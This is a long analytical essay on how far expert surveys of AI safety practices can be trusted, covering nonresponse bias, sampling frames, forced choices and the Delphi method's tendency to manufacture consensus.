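Two studies suggest how much forced choices can reduce apparent support. In the 1974 experiment on women in politics, the share who said men are better suited to politics was 14 points lower when respondents had to choose between alternatives. In the 2024 AI survey, average support was 61% in the ratings and 37% in the top-ten task. Support fell by 13 points for third-party audits, 37 for advanced researcher access and 5 for prohibiting high-stakes applications.

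None of these drops in the AI survey shows that people had overstated their approval. Someone who sincerely approves of 20 measures still has to leave out half of them when she may choose only ten. The average is 37% whether every expert wants all 27 measures or thinks they are all useless. Ranking and best-worst scaling have the same limitation. To find out whether experts want a practice at all, researchers must also let them choose nothing, for example by adding "neither package" to each pair in a conjoint study.

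### What companies did about pausing

What companies do is a limited check on whether a practice is worth its cost, because they have to pay for what they promise. The 2023 statement on pausing had a mean of 1.6, and by 2025 some companies had made the idea part of their policies. In the thresholds survey, Schuett and colleagues cite three company frameworks for such commitments, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

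In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The organisers of a public statement criticising the company cited this decision in November, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

That month, ten companies and six countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common risk limits. Outside audits and incident reporting were also the two most popular choices in the 2024 top-ten task. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Google and Meta did not. A company that signs can still decide that testing isn't appropriate for a particular model, much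 as a survey respondent could interpret "appropriate" in her own way.

These decisions don't show that the experts were insincere, most obviously because the experts didn't make them. About half of the 2023 respondents worked at AGI labs, and only one of the 33 who agreed to be named was at Anthropic. An employee who sincerely wants her company to pause can be overruled, and a professor has no say in the decision.

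Competition can also keep a company from adopting a practice even if everyone there would prefer that the whole industry adopt it. The table gives invented payoffs for two labs that have both found dangerous capabilities. Lab A's payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better.

| | Lab B pauses | Lab B continues |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Lab A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both labs do better if both pause (3 each) than if both continue (1 each). But Lab A gains by continuing whether Lab B pauses (4 instead of 3) or continues (1 instead of 0). Lab B faces the same incentives, so both continue. An expert who says that labs should pause is right that a joint pause would be better for both, and the labs' failure to pause isn't evidence that she was insincere.

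Participants in the workshop accompanying the 2023 survey expected this problem. They pointed out that labs might give up profits for safety only if other labs did the same, and that a lab may keep racing because it fears that "a less responsible actor" will get there first. Schuett and colleagues also considered the feasibility of coordinated pausing an open question.

The wording "AGI labs should pause" did not specify whether a lab should stop even if its rivals carry on. The 92% who agreed could include respondents who gave the statement the top score because they wanted all labs to pause together, but who thought a lone pause would achieve little. It could also include respondents who thought each lab has a duty to stop regardless of the others. If a lab dropped a unilateral commitment to pause, the first group could see that as compatible with the statement, while the second would see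 it as a clear step back.

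## Who is invited and who answers

In a 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, 92% of respondents, or 47 people, agreed that labs should pause. The argument's fourth premise is that such respondents represent the field, which depends on both whom the researchers invited and who answered. They invited 92 people, and 41 did not answer. Reminders and rewards can persuade more of the invited to take part, but they don't add experts whom the researchers overlooked or left out.

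### How nonresponse changes a percentage

*Nonresponse bias* is the error that occurs when the invited people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't. A low response rate does not cause it by itself. If supporters and opponents of audits are equally likely to answer, a survey with a 10% response rate measures support accurately, apart from chance. But even a survey with a 60% response rate overstates support if opponents are less likely to answer.

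Suppose that each invited person has some probability *p* of answering and an opinion *y*, which is 1 if she supports a practice and 0 if she doesn't. Someone with a probability of 0.6 is three times as likely to end up in the results as someone with a probability of 0.2. The respondents' average opinion should therefore be close to the average of *p* × *y* divided by the average of *p*. Subtracting the average opinion of everyone invited leaves the bias:

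bias = Cov(*p*, *y*) / *p̄*

The covariance, Cov(*p*, *y*), is positive if supporters are more likely to answer than opponents, and zero if opinion and answering are unrelated. When fewer people answer, the mean response probability, *p̄*, is lower, and the same covariance produces a larger bias.

Suppose 70 of the 92 people invited in 2023 supported some practice and 22 opposed it. If supporters answered with a probability of 0.65 and opponents with a probability of 0.25, we would expect answers from 45.5 supporters and 5.5 opponents. The total of 51 matches the actual number of respondents. Support would be 89% among the respondents but only 76% among the invited. The formula gives the same gap of 13 percentage points. The covariance is 0.76 × 0.24 × (0.65 − 0.25) = 0.073, and dividing it by the mean response probability of 0.554 gives 0.13.

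These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the bias depends only on their ratio. In the example, supporters are 2.6 times as likely to answer as opponents, so the ratio of supporters to opponents is 2.6 times as high among respondents as among the invited. The table uses this relationship to work backwards from three published results from 2023, treating everyone who did not endorse a practice as an opponent.

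| Support among respondents | Support among the invited if supporters were 1.5 times as likely to answer | If they were 2.6 times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 98% (third-party audits) | 97% | 95% |
| 85% (the average practice) | 79% | 69% |
| 42% (notifying other labs) | 33% | 22% |

The near-unanimous results hardly change. If only 70% of those invited supported audits, then 50 of the 64 supporters answered but only 1 of the 28 others did. Supporters would have been more than 20 times as likely to answer, which is hard to believe because the researchers chose whom to invite partly by their willingness to take part. Results in the middle of the range depend much more on who answered. The table probably exaggerates the problem for notifying other labs, though, because most of those who didn't endorse it were neutral or unsure, and they have little reason to avoid a survey.

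### What the silent invitees could have thought

We can also set limits on support among all 92 people invited in 2023 without guessing any probabilities. Of the 51 who responded, 50 agreed with third-party audits. Support would be 50/92, or 54%, if all 41 who did not respond were against audits, and 91/92, or 99%, if they were all in favour. So most of the people invited favoured audits, provided that the 50 meant what they answered. On the same condition, a narrow majority favoured pausing, since its 47 supporters put support at 51% or more. We can't tell whether a majority favoured notifying other labs, because support could be anywhere from 17% to 76%.

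When most people don't answer a survey, the share of all invitees who agree could fall anywhere in a wide range. In the 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues, agreement that incident reporting and information sharing would be effective reached 91% for one kind of risk, or about 69 of 76 respondents. Another 227 invitees did not answer, so the share among all 303 could be as low as 23% or as high as 98%. In the thresholds survey, about 160 people rated the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds. Even if all of them had agreed, support among the 379 people invited could have been as low as 42%.

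It is implausible that every invitee who didn't respond opposed audits or incident reporting. The lower limits are still useful because they show how much support the answers establish without assumptions about the people who didn't respond.

The same calculation can't be done for experts who were never invited. The lower limit of 54% support for audits depends on knowing that exactly 41 answers are missing. If the field had 200 members, the 50 supporters would guarantee only 25% support, and if it had 1,000, only 5%. Without a register of the field, nobody knows its size, and the guaranteed share could be close to zero. A perfect response rate would not have helped, because the answers would still have come only from the 92 people invited.

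### Who tends to answer

In experiments published in 2004, Robert Groves, Stanley Presser and Sarah Dipko showed that people are more willing to take part in surveys on topics that interest them. This interest biases results only if it correlates with the opinion being measured, which it does for some questions but not others. Groves and Emilia Peytcheva later compared 59 studies that had estimated nonresponse bias directly, and found that the response rate was a poor guide to the size of the bias. Much of the variation in bias was between questions within the same survey. The 2023 survey's 55% response rate is therefore only mildly reassuring, and a rate of 10% doesn't by itself discredit a result.

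Interest in AI and opinion of it seem to go together. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) asked people whether they would join a survey panel that combines humans and AI. Those who were likely to join viewed AI more favourably than those who were unlikely to (3.63 against 3.13 on the study's scale). These are stated intentions, and an invitation to work with AI appeals to people who like it. A survey on AI safety practices might instead attract people who are worried about AI, or opponents of regulation who want policymakers to hear them, so we can't be certain which way selection would skew the results.

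Some experts refuse to answer because they object to the subject. When Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed researchers in 2012 and 2013 about when AI would match humans in most jobs, a keynote speaker at a conference on the philosophy of AI replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." According to *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), Müller and Bostrom then chose 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three did, and their answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected such AI later than respondents did. But the other 25 still didn't answer, and anyone who shared the keynote speaker's objection would presumably be among them.

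### Frames and response patterns in the AI surveys

Surveys on AI safety vary widely in their response rates and sampling frames. The table includes two surveys on related questions. *Expert Survey*, by O'Brien and colleagues, covers research priorities, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) covers AI researchers' views on catastrophic risk.

| Survey | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Main source of names |
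|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practices, 2023 | 92 | 51 | 55% | The researchers' own selection of safety and governance experts |
| Thresholds, 2024 | 379 | 166 | 44% | The OECD's network of AI experts |
| Measures, 2024 | 303 | 76 | 25% | Publications, recommendations and professional contacts |
| *Expert Survey* | 515 | 53 | 10% | Authors of technical papers on safety and security |
| Field | 1,090 | 111 | 10% | Authors at a large machine learning conference |

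The 2023 response rate is the highest, and Schuett and colleagues call it high compared with previous surveys of AI researchers. But they considered availability and willingness when choosing whom to invite, so they may not have invited people who seemed unlikely to answer. In a survey sent to every author at a conference, those people would count as non-respondents. Selecting invitees this way raises the response rate without making the respondents any more typical of the field.

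Schuett and colleagues also concede that their sampling frame probably favoured experts they knew, and that it leaned strongly towards people with a record in AGI safety and governance. The list of 33 named respondents fits this description. Eleven worked at Google DeepMind, one listed the authors' own organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI, as his affiliation, and none listed OpenAI. The 18 unnamed respondents may have been a different mix, since they include about half of the lab staff who answered.

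All 92 invitees were also invited to a one-hour online workshop on how to create best practices, held three days before the survey closed. The 21 people who came were reminded to fill in the questionnaire. People who attend such a workshop probably already think that labs need safety practices, so the reminder reached those most likely to agree. Those who answered afterwards had also just heard their colleagues discuss the subject. However, at most 21 of the 51 respondents attended, and many of them may have answered before the workshop. Schuett and colleagues also sent follow-up emails in the last three days, partly to make the respondents more representative of the sampling frame, and these may have brought in some less enthusiastic people.

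Uuk and colleagues report more about who did not answer. They publish the make-up of both their 303 invitees and their 76 respondents, so we can estimate the response rate for each group of experts from the percentages.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 114 | 31 | 27% |
| Non-profit organisations | 103 | 30 | 29% |
| Industry | 52 | 6 | 12% |
| Junior | 36 | 14 | 39% |
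| Senior | 100 | 19 | 19% |
| Living in the UK | 47 | 17 | 36% |
| Living in the US | 164 | 31 | 19% |

People from industry made up 17.2% of those invited but only 7.9% of respondents. Company staff may need permission to comment on rules that would bind their employer. They may also have been wary of the survey because three of the six authors worked for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. Uuk and colleagues point out that, with so few industry respondents, they may have missed practical knowledge about whether the measures are feasible.

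They also suggest that a strong response from AI safety specialists may have given too much weight to those most concerned about AI. The response rates offer little support for this. About 27% of the safety specialists answered, the same rate as specialists in discrimination and bias and only slightly above the overall 25%. The most worried people within each specialism may still have been the most likely to answer, but comparing specialisms cannot show whether they were.

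Researchers can correct for an imbalance between groups by *weighting*, which means counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily. Each industry respondent would count for 17.2/7.9, or about 2.2 people. If half of the industry respondents and 80% of everyone else considered a measure effective, weighting would lower the total from 78% to 75%. So even a large difference of opinion between industry and the rest would have changed the 2024 results only slightly. This assumes that the six people from industry who answered think like the 46 who didn't, which is a strong assumption with such a small sample.

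For the thresholds survey, Schuett and colleagues invited a broader group, mostly from the OECD's expert network. But network members advise the OECD on AI policy, and people who doubt that policy can do much good are unlikely to have joined. The other 111 invitees were AI researchers from outside the network, with a median of 2,250 citations. The organisers extended the deadline three times to let more people take part.

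Many respondents did not finish the survey. Between 158 and 161 people rated each statement under the first of the 13 questions, but only 112 to 114 rated each one under the last. (The paper's flow chart shows 116 people who finished and 55 who did not, which adds up to 171 instead of 166.) Many may have got tired of rating 98 statements. Others may have stopped because they disliked the assumption that AI governance needs thresholds, which would make the later respondents more favourable to thresholds than the earlier ones. Comparing an early statement with a late one, such as how rigorous checks should become as AI improves, therefore means comparing slightly different groups of people.

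Respondents to *Expert Survey* also chose which of 105 research areas to rate, which added a further selection. O'Brien and colleagues had recruited mainly people who had published in these areas and encouraged them to rate only areas they knew well, so many respondents were probably judging the importance of their own work. The top-ranked area got a perfect 5.00 for importance, but only three people rated it. Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area as both important and tractable. The paper presents this as a strong signal, but most researchers would say as much about the subject they had chosen to work on. O'Brien and colleagues reply that asking everyone to rate areas within their expertise at least spreads the bias evenly, which is a fair defence of the ranking but not of the high scores.

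### What the large surveys of AI researchers checked

Broader surveys of AI researchers have done more to find out who doesn't respond. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) compared 406 respondents with 399 randomly chosen non-respondents from a 2016 survey of authors at two machine learning conferences. The non-respondents had more citations on average (4,528 against 2,741) and had spent longer in the field (11.1 years against 8.6). *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar check on a 2019 survey. Respondents were more likely to work in academia and had lower h-indexes, a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite that work. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), which seems to use data from the same survey, calls the skew towards academics a common response bias in surveys of AI talent.

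Senior people and company staff, who were scarce among the 2024 respondents, tend to be scarce in other surveys too. Neither paper on the 2019 survey treated the imbalance as serious. It may matter more for safety practices than for forecasts, because senior company staff would have to implement the practices.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the largest of these surveys and one of the most careful. It collected answers from 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. Only about 15% of those invited took part, according to the 2024 preprint, but the invitations gave few clues about the content, which made it harder for people to stay away because of their views. A reader commenting on Grace's post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) nevertheless argued that researchers who aren't worried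 about AI may not have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently. In October 2025, the surveys' leader defended the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which also mentions a further round from 2024 whose results were still to come.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed AI researchers in May 2024 about whether AI systems could have experiences. Researchers were told only that the survey had something to do with AI, and participants were paid the equivalent of $50, but only 6.2% of those who received the invitation ended up in the sample. Most of the others can't have been avoiding the topic, because they didn't know what it was. The 6.2% may still be atypical, but hiding the topic removes one of the more worrying reasons why they might be.

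The 2023 invitation was to a workshop on AGI safety and governance practices, so invitees knew the subject, and anyone who thought AGI was a silly idea could decline for that reason.

Most of these checks compare careers and demographics, which are only indirectly related to opinions. *Hybrid Panels* found that people who were likely to join the panel had about the same level of education as people who weren't, but their attitudes to AI differed by half a point. A check on education alone would not have detected this difference.

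Two newer surveys of scientists had data more closely related to opinions. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used the field, publications, citations and previous involvement with AI of everyone the researchers contacted to estimate how likely each type of person was to answer. It then gave more weight to types who rarely did. Previous involvement with AI is probably a better guide to a scientist's views on AI than citation count. But weighting still relies on the assumption that people who answered think like people of the same type who didn't.

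*Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) randomly varied the rewards and reminders that academics received in its survey. Some groups were therefore pushed harder than others to take part, but the groups' views should differ only by chance. If a group with more reminders has a higher response rate and also gives different answers, reluctant people probably hold different views from those who respond readily, and the researchers can use the difference to correct the results. In 2023, by contrast, only invitees who had chosen to attend the workshop heard the extra reminder, so comparing them with the others would mostly show how keen they already were.

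### Who counts as an expert?

Schuett and colleagues have a good reply to the worry about their small sample. They argue that AGI safety and governance was a small field and that the 92 invitees included a large share of its leading experts. Sampling error is less of a concern when 51 responses come from perhaps 150 specialists, a third of the field, than when they come from a country's 40 million voters. And since a regulator wants informed advice, it would be odd to add the views of people who haven't studied dangerous capabilities.

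This is a good answer to the complaint that 51 respondents are too few. It doesn't address the 41 people who didn't answer, and it assumes that people with a record in AGI safety are the right population. The Unjournal's first evaluator asked whether the respondents came disproportionately from "individuals already aligned with AGI safety priorities". The evaluation's abstract lists the over-representation of safety-minded respondents as one of the paper's key limitations.

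Field's survey suggests how much the choice of population could matter. Respondents rated the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. On whether we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, the averages were 1.29, 2.93 and 2.71. The published averages are consistent with a group of only seven safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through a single fellowship programme, but gaps this large are unlikely to be pure chance.

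Field also found that many AI researchers knew little about safety research. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Researchers who knew the term better were somewhat less likely to think the risks overstated (a correlation of -0.23). Field suggests that some researchers are sceptical because they are unfamiliar with the research. If he is right, the views of safety specialists deserve more weight, just as we trust epidemiologists on epidemics more than we trust other doctors.

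But the correlation could also run the other way. People who are already worried about AI have a reason to read the safety literature, and those who find the subject misguided will seldom publish on it. A researcher who selects experts by their publications on AGI safety would then also select for concern, even if she applied the criterion fairly. Every specialism has this problem to some extent, but it is worse in a young one, which has few past predictions or accidents to show whether the specialists or the sceptics know better.

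The gap between specialists and others also depends on the question. All three groups in Field's survey agreed on average that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (4.71 for safety researchers, 3.95 for academics and 3.71 for industry). All three disagreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, and industry disagreed most. Grace and colleagues surveyed a far larger group and report broad agreement that research on reducing AI risks deserves higher priority. Sceptics could have skipped these surveys too, but both mainly invited people who had published at machine learning conferences rather than safety specialists. Support for some precaution therefore seems to extend well beyond the people invited in 2023. Neither survey shows whether this broader group wants outside audits or board risk committees.

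Other definitions of an expert would produce different lists. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a long-term panel on AI progress, looked for the people whom policymakers and other leaders would be "most inclined to consult", Gizmodo reported. This suits a survey of the advice governments are likely to hear, but it also favours people who are already prominent, whatever the reason. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

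A similar caution applies to safety practices, which draw on many kinds of knowledge. Someone who builds tests for dangerous capabilities is an expert on that survey item, but she may never have worked with an internal audit team or defended a network against foreign spies. Schuett and colleagues recommend that future surveys include safety engineers, scholars of organisations, and people from aviation or nuclear power. The quarter of respondents who did not know whether labs should adopt enterprise risk management were leading experts on AGI safety, but an airline risk manager would have been better qualified to answer that item. The 2023 ratings therefore carry more authority for capability evaluations and red teaming, which many respondents worked on or studied, than for chief risk officers and board committees.

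## Delphi panels and whether more rounds help

The 2023 respondents rated each practice once, in less than 15 seconds on average, without seeing anyone else's answers. In the *Delphi method*, experts answer a survey in several anonymous rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's. If they still endorsed nearly every practice after reading each other's objections, their agreement would look more considered. But they may agree more just because they have seen that others agree, and then extra rounds would make the problem worse.

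Researchers at RAND, a US think tank, developed the Delphi method around 1950. Khodyakov (2023) describes its goal as exploring whether consensus exists among "a diverse group of handpicked experts", often where empirical evidence is missing. Häder (1996), in *Zur Evaluation der Delphi-Technik*, cites an estimate that researchers had run about 1,500 Delphi studies by 1979, and mentions topics from horse races to possible military targets.

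### From the first list to the last round

A Delphi on AI safety practices could go like this:

1. Panellists answer an open question, such as what AI companies should do to reduce risks, and the researchers turn the answers into a list of items. Many studies skip this step and start from a list that the researchers wrote.
2. Each panellist rates every item and can explain her ratings.
3. The researchers send everyone a summary of the group's ratings, usually with some of the comments but without names.
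4. Panellists rate the items again, and can keep or change their earlier answers.
5. The researchers repeat the feedback and the ratings until they meet a stopping rule.

A Delphi study can stop after a fixed number of rounds, at a set level of agreement such as 75%, or at stability, when the ratings have stopped changing. Suppose that half of the panel strongly supports a licence for large training runs and half strongly opposes it, in both rounds two and three. A researcher waiting for 75% agreement would have to go on or report failure. One looking for stability could stop and report that the panel is split, which a regulator would want to know.

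Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reports that in RAND's early experiments a wide spread of first-round answers typically narrowed in each later round. We would therefore expect almost any Delphi panel to converge, and convergence by itself doesn't show that the panellists learned something.

### Which premises another round can repair

Extra rounds are most useful for making ratings better reflect what respondents think of the statements. Panellists can explain how they understood a word like "appropriate", and the researchers can reword the statement before the next round. Someone who had worked with enterprise risk management could also have told the others what it involves. But a person who tends to agree with any statement will probably agree again, especially after learning that 90% of her colleagues agreed.

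An open first round, in which panellists propose the practices that everyone later rates, could also produce a fairer list. But panellists mostly propose practices they want. A panel that favours safeguards will seldom suggest a practice just to reject it, so the researchers would still have to add disputed options.

Whether panellists in a Delphi consider a practice's drawbacks depends on what they write to each other. If one of them comments that audits would delay every release by two months, the whole panel may take that into account. But the ratings won't show how long a delay the panel would accept unless the researchers ask.

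More rounds cannot make a panel more representative of the field. They take more time, so some panellists drop out, and a Delphi that began with the 51 people who answered in 2023 would probably have ended with fewer.

### Do panellists learn or conform?

The harshest early critique of Delphi came from RAND itself, in a report for the US Air Force. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974) concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and that institutions should stop using it until experiments had established its methods. Sackman had examined about 150 of several hundred studies, and acknowledged that he had not proved his suspicion that most Delphi results were unreliable.

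Sackman thought Delphi produced "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He argued that panellists who see the median have in effect seen the "correct" answer. Holdouts face another tedious pass through the same questions, and even stubborn ones may give in to spare everyone the trouble. He pointed to a 1969 finding by Norman Dalkey, one of the method's developers, that showing panellists the medians alone produced as much consensus as showing them the medians with reasons. If the reasons were what changed people's answers, including them should have produced more consensus.

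He compared Delphi to a 1936 experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. In a completely dark room, a fixed point of light seems to drift. Sherif asked people how far it had moved, first alone and then in groups of two or three where they could hear each other's estimates. Within three group sessions, their estimates had come close together. The comparison is instructive but probably exaggerates the danger for surveys of AI practices. Most experts have some knowledge of audits to draw on, whereas Sherif's participants were judging a movement that didn't exist. They also gave their answers aloud, while Delphi panellists are anonymous.

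Sackman also worried that respondents answered too quickly. When he took part in a Delphi with 207 questions, he needed 65 minutes, or 19 seconds per question, and he told its director that he had no confidence in his answers. The 2023 respondents were faster still. A second round gives respondents more information, but if they hurry through it, they may not think any more carefully about their answers.

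Sackman used Douglas McGregor's 1938 study to show how easily information can sway a group. McGregor asked people to predict the following year's membership of the US Communist Party. One group of 246 answered first without any information and later with past membership figures that McGregor had multiplied by five. Another group of 376 received the correct figures.

| | No figures | Correct figures | Figures five times too high |
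|---|---|---|---|
| Middle half of the predictions | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 33,000 to 38,000 | 160,000 to 180,000 |
| Share predicting 150,000 to 200,000 | 7% | 0.3% | 76% |

McGregor's participants, given false membership figures, agreed closely on an answer that was far too high. Sackman calls this roughly analogous to a second Delphi round, but the participants saw false facts, which they had reason to trust, and not a false group opinion. The study shows that close agreement can rest on a shared error, but leaves open whether panellists would follow a majority that gave no evidence.

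An experiment published in 1975 tested that more directly. A class rated nine goals for an imaginary transport project on a nine-point scale over four rounds, and saw the group's ratings after each round. After the first round, the researchers secretly changed the results for the goal of keeping construction and operating costs low, so that the group seemed to care about this goal much less than it did. They picked this goal because the participants had seemed to agree on it and would be surprised by the false results.

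In the second round, several participants lowered their ratings towards the false average. The researchers then showed the real second-round results, and in the third round the ratings went most of the way back. The goal's mean was 6.14 in the first round and 5.86 in the last. (The published means fit a class of 21, so this is a drop of six points shared among 21 people.)

The researchers concluded that participants wanted to move closer to what they believed the group thought. The second round supports this, since the false average contained no information about the project or their classmates' views. The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Between the first and last rounds, the means of two goals that nobody had tampered with moved by 0.6 and 0.9 points, so a drop of 0.3 could be ordinary drift. There was also no comparison group that saw only true results. The participants were a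 class judging a hypothetical project, and leading AI experts who had debated audits for years would presumably be harder to sway, at least on that subject.

Later reviewers disagreed about the evidence. Fred Woudenberg reviewed quantitative Delphi studies in 1991 and found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgements, or that panels reached consensus by sharing information. He thought panellists reached consensus mainly because seeing the group statistics put pressure on them to conform. Gene Rowe and George Wright were more favourable in 1999. They counted 12 studies in which Delphi groups did better than the pooled answers of people who had not interacted, two in which they did worse and two in which they did equally well. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, Delphi groups did better five times, worse once and equally well twice. But Rowe and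 Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures, and cautioned that the typical laboratory Delphi differed a lot from the original idea.

Some of the comparisons with discussion groups may also have been unfair. Sackman objected that in one often-cited experiment on economic forecasts, the discussion groups had no leader and had to spend a fixed time on each question. In another study, groups that met in person did substantially better than Delphi groups at estimating the work needed for a software project.

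These reviews count a Delphi as successful if it gets closer to an answer that researchers can check, such as next quarter's economic figures. If panellists' errors are independent, moving towards the group usually improves such estimates, so following the majority can be sensible. Researchers have no such answer for the statement that AI labs should pause development. Rowe and Wright's tallies are therefore a reason to use Delphi for forecasts, but we can't use them to judge whether a panel that agrees more about safety practices in round three has also become wiser.

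### How conformity changes a percentage

A little conformity can change the headline result even if it leaves the average alone. Suppose that ten panellists rate a practice from 1 to 9, and that the researchers count ratings of 7 or more as support. The first-round ratings are

9, 9, 8, 8, 7, 7, 6, 6, 5, 3

Six of the ten support the practice, and the median is 7. The researchers show everyone the median, and each panellist who gave a different rating moves one point towards it:

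8, 8, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 6, 4

Measured support for the practice has now risen from six of the ten panelists to eight, even though the mean is still 6.8 and nobody has heard an argument.

The same conformity would lower measured support if the median were below 7, because people just above the cutoff would drop below it. Conformity therefore exaggerates the group's existing view. On a list like the one from 2023, where most respondents agreed with 49 of the 50 practices, it would mostly raise measured support.

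### Dissenters who leave

Measured consensus can also rise without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 100 panellists rate a practice, with 70 in favour and 30 against, and the researchers have set the threshold for consensus at 75%. Before the final round, 7 supporters and 12 opponents drop out, the opponents perhaps because they are tired of defending a minority view. That leaves 63 supporters and 18 opponents, so support is now 63/81, or 78%, and the researchers can report a consensus.

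This is nonresponse bias again, but within the panel researchers can do more about it because they know how the people who left had voted. They can compare the first-round ratings of those who stayed and those who left, or keep counting each person's last rating. In the example, keeping the last ratings would leave support at 70%, below the threshold. Neither remedy works for a panellist who would have changed her mind if she had stayed, or for one who left before rating anything.

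### What counts as consensus

Researchers can also create consensus by defining it after seeing the results. An item with 72% agreement counts as consensus if the threshold is 70%, but not if it is 75%.

In 2014, Ivan Diamond and colleagues published a systematic review of a random sample of 100 Delphi studies from 2000 to 2009. Of these, 98 aimed to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it, 64 of them in advance. The most common definition was a percentage of agreement, with a median threshold of 75%. Researchers in 86 studies concluded that their panels had reached consensus, but only 42 of those studies had specified a threshold beforehand. Reaching consensus played a part in when researchers stopped in only 23 of the 100 studies, while 70 ended after a set number of rounds.

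A reader of the other 44 studies could not tell whether the researchers had set the threshold before or after seeing the panel's answers. That doesn't mean the researchers manipulated the result, since some may have set a threshold beforehand and forgotten to report it.

Two guidelines are meant to prevent this. CREDES, which researchers in palliative care published in 2017, asks Delphi researchers to define consensus in advance unless the study is exploratory. They should also say beforehand how they will handle items that do and don't reach consensus, and when they will stop. CREDES treats stable disagreement as a finding, and cautions that a consensus isn't necessarily correct. ACCORD, a 35-item checklist from 2024, covers the reporting of consensus methods across biomedicine. It asks researchers to describe, among other things, how they chose panellists, how many took part in each step,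 and which items they changed or removed and why.

A study could follow both guidelines and still report inflated agreement. Setting a 75% threshold in advance does little to prevent this if every item on the list is popular. In 2023, an average of 85.2% of respondents agreed with a practice after one round, so the average practice would have passed without any feedback.

### The same problem in medicine

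Medical researchers have long experience with lists on which almost everything seems important. *Consensus methods for medical and health services research* names Delphi as one of two consensus methods common in the field. One use of Delphi is to agree on a *core outcome set*, a short list of results that every clinical trial for a condition should measure, so that researchers can compare the trials. Patients and clinicians typically rate each outcome from 1 to 9, where 7 to 9 means critical. A common rule keeps an outcome if at least 70% rate it 7 or higher and fewer than 15% rate it 3 or lower.

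Delphi panels that choose outcomes for clinical trials closely resemble surveys of AI safety practices. Researchers compile outcomes that earlier studies measured or patients mentioned, so somebody already thought each one mattered. Few people want to tell a patient that pain or incontinence isn't critical, and panellists can rate as many outcomes critical as they like. Panels therefore often rate far more outcomes as critical than a trial could measure.

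Angus McNair and colleagues published a core outcome set for colorectal cancer surgery in 2016. Their first questionnaire had 91 items. They retained 45 outcomes after the first round and 23 after the second, and meetings then reduced the list to 12. The panel could evidently distinguish between more and less important outcomes, but two rounds of ratings still left almost twice as many as the final set contained.

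The list could have shrunk even if panellists did not become more critical, because researchers can drop items or tighten the rule between rounds. But the list also had to be short to be useful, since a core outcome set with 45 outcomes would be useless to most trials. The AI surveys had no such constraint, so the researchers running the 2023 survey did not have to stop at 12 practices.

### The 2026 study of AI risks

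The largest Delphi related to the AI surveys is the study of 24 AI risks by Saeri and colleagues, led by a team at MIT and the University of Queensland. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts judged how severe each risk was, who was responsible for it and who was vulnerable to it. They did not rate safety practices, so the study is not evidence for or against the 2023 consensus, but it shows how a large Delphi on AI works.

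The researchers invited people from their own database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, and asked panellists to nominate colleagues. They tracked 826 invitations through these two channels, and 163 people (20%) completed the survey. If all 163 are among the 272 panellists, about 109 others (40% of the panel) came through outreach in professional networks or a public self-nomination form. All panellists needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

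The panel was broader than the one from 2023. Its members came from 37 countries, although 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe. Only 9 of the 227 panellists who gave their type of organisation worked at a frontier AI company, whereas about half of the 2023 respondents worked at AGI labs. But Saeri and colleagues concede that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. They add that panellists rated only the risks they said they knew about and may be especially concerned about those.

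To rate the severity of each risk, panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in financial losses within five years. They rated each risk under "business as usual" and under a scenario in which companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. On average, they gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm under business as usual and about 12% with pragmatic efforts. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm in the first scenario, and five in the second.

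Having panellists divide points among severity levels is better than an agreement scale in one respect. A panellist who puts more points on catastrophe has to take them from another level, so she can't give every level the top score. But she can still rate all 24 risks as equally dire, because each risk has its own points.

The format could also raise the estimates for catastrophe. Someone who has no idea how severe a risk is may spread her points evenly, which puts 20% on each level. If a quarter of the panel did that and everyone else put 2% on catastrophe, the average would be 6.5%. Psychologists call this partition dependence, because the answer depends on how the researchers divided the scale. The study doesn't show whether this happened, but the possibility is a reason for caution about the finding that all 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe with pragmatic efforts.

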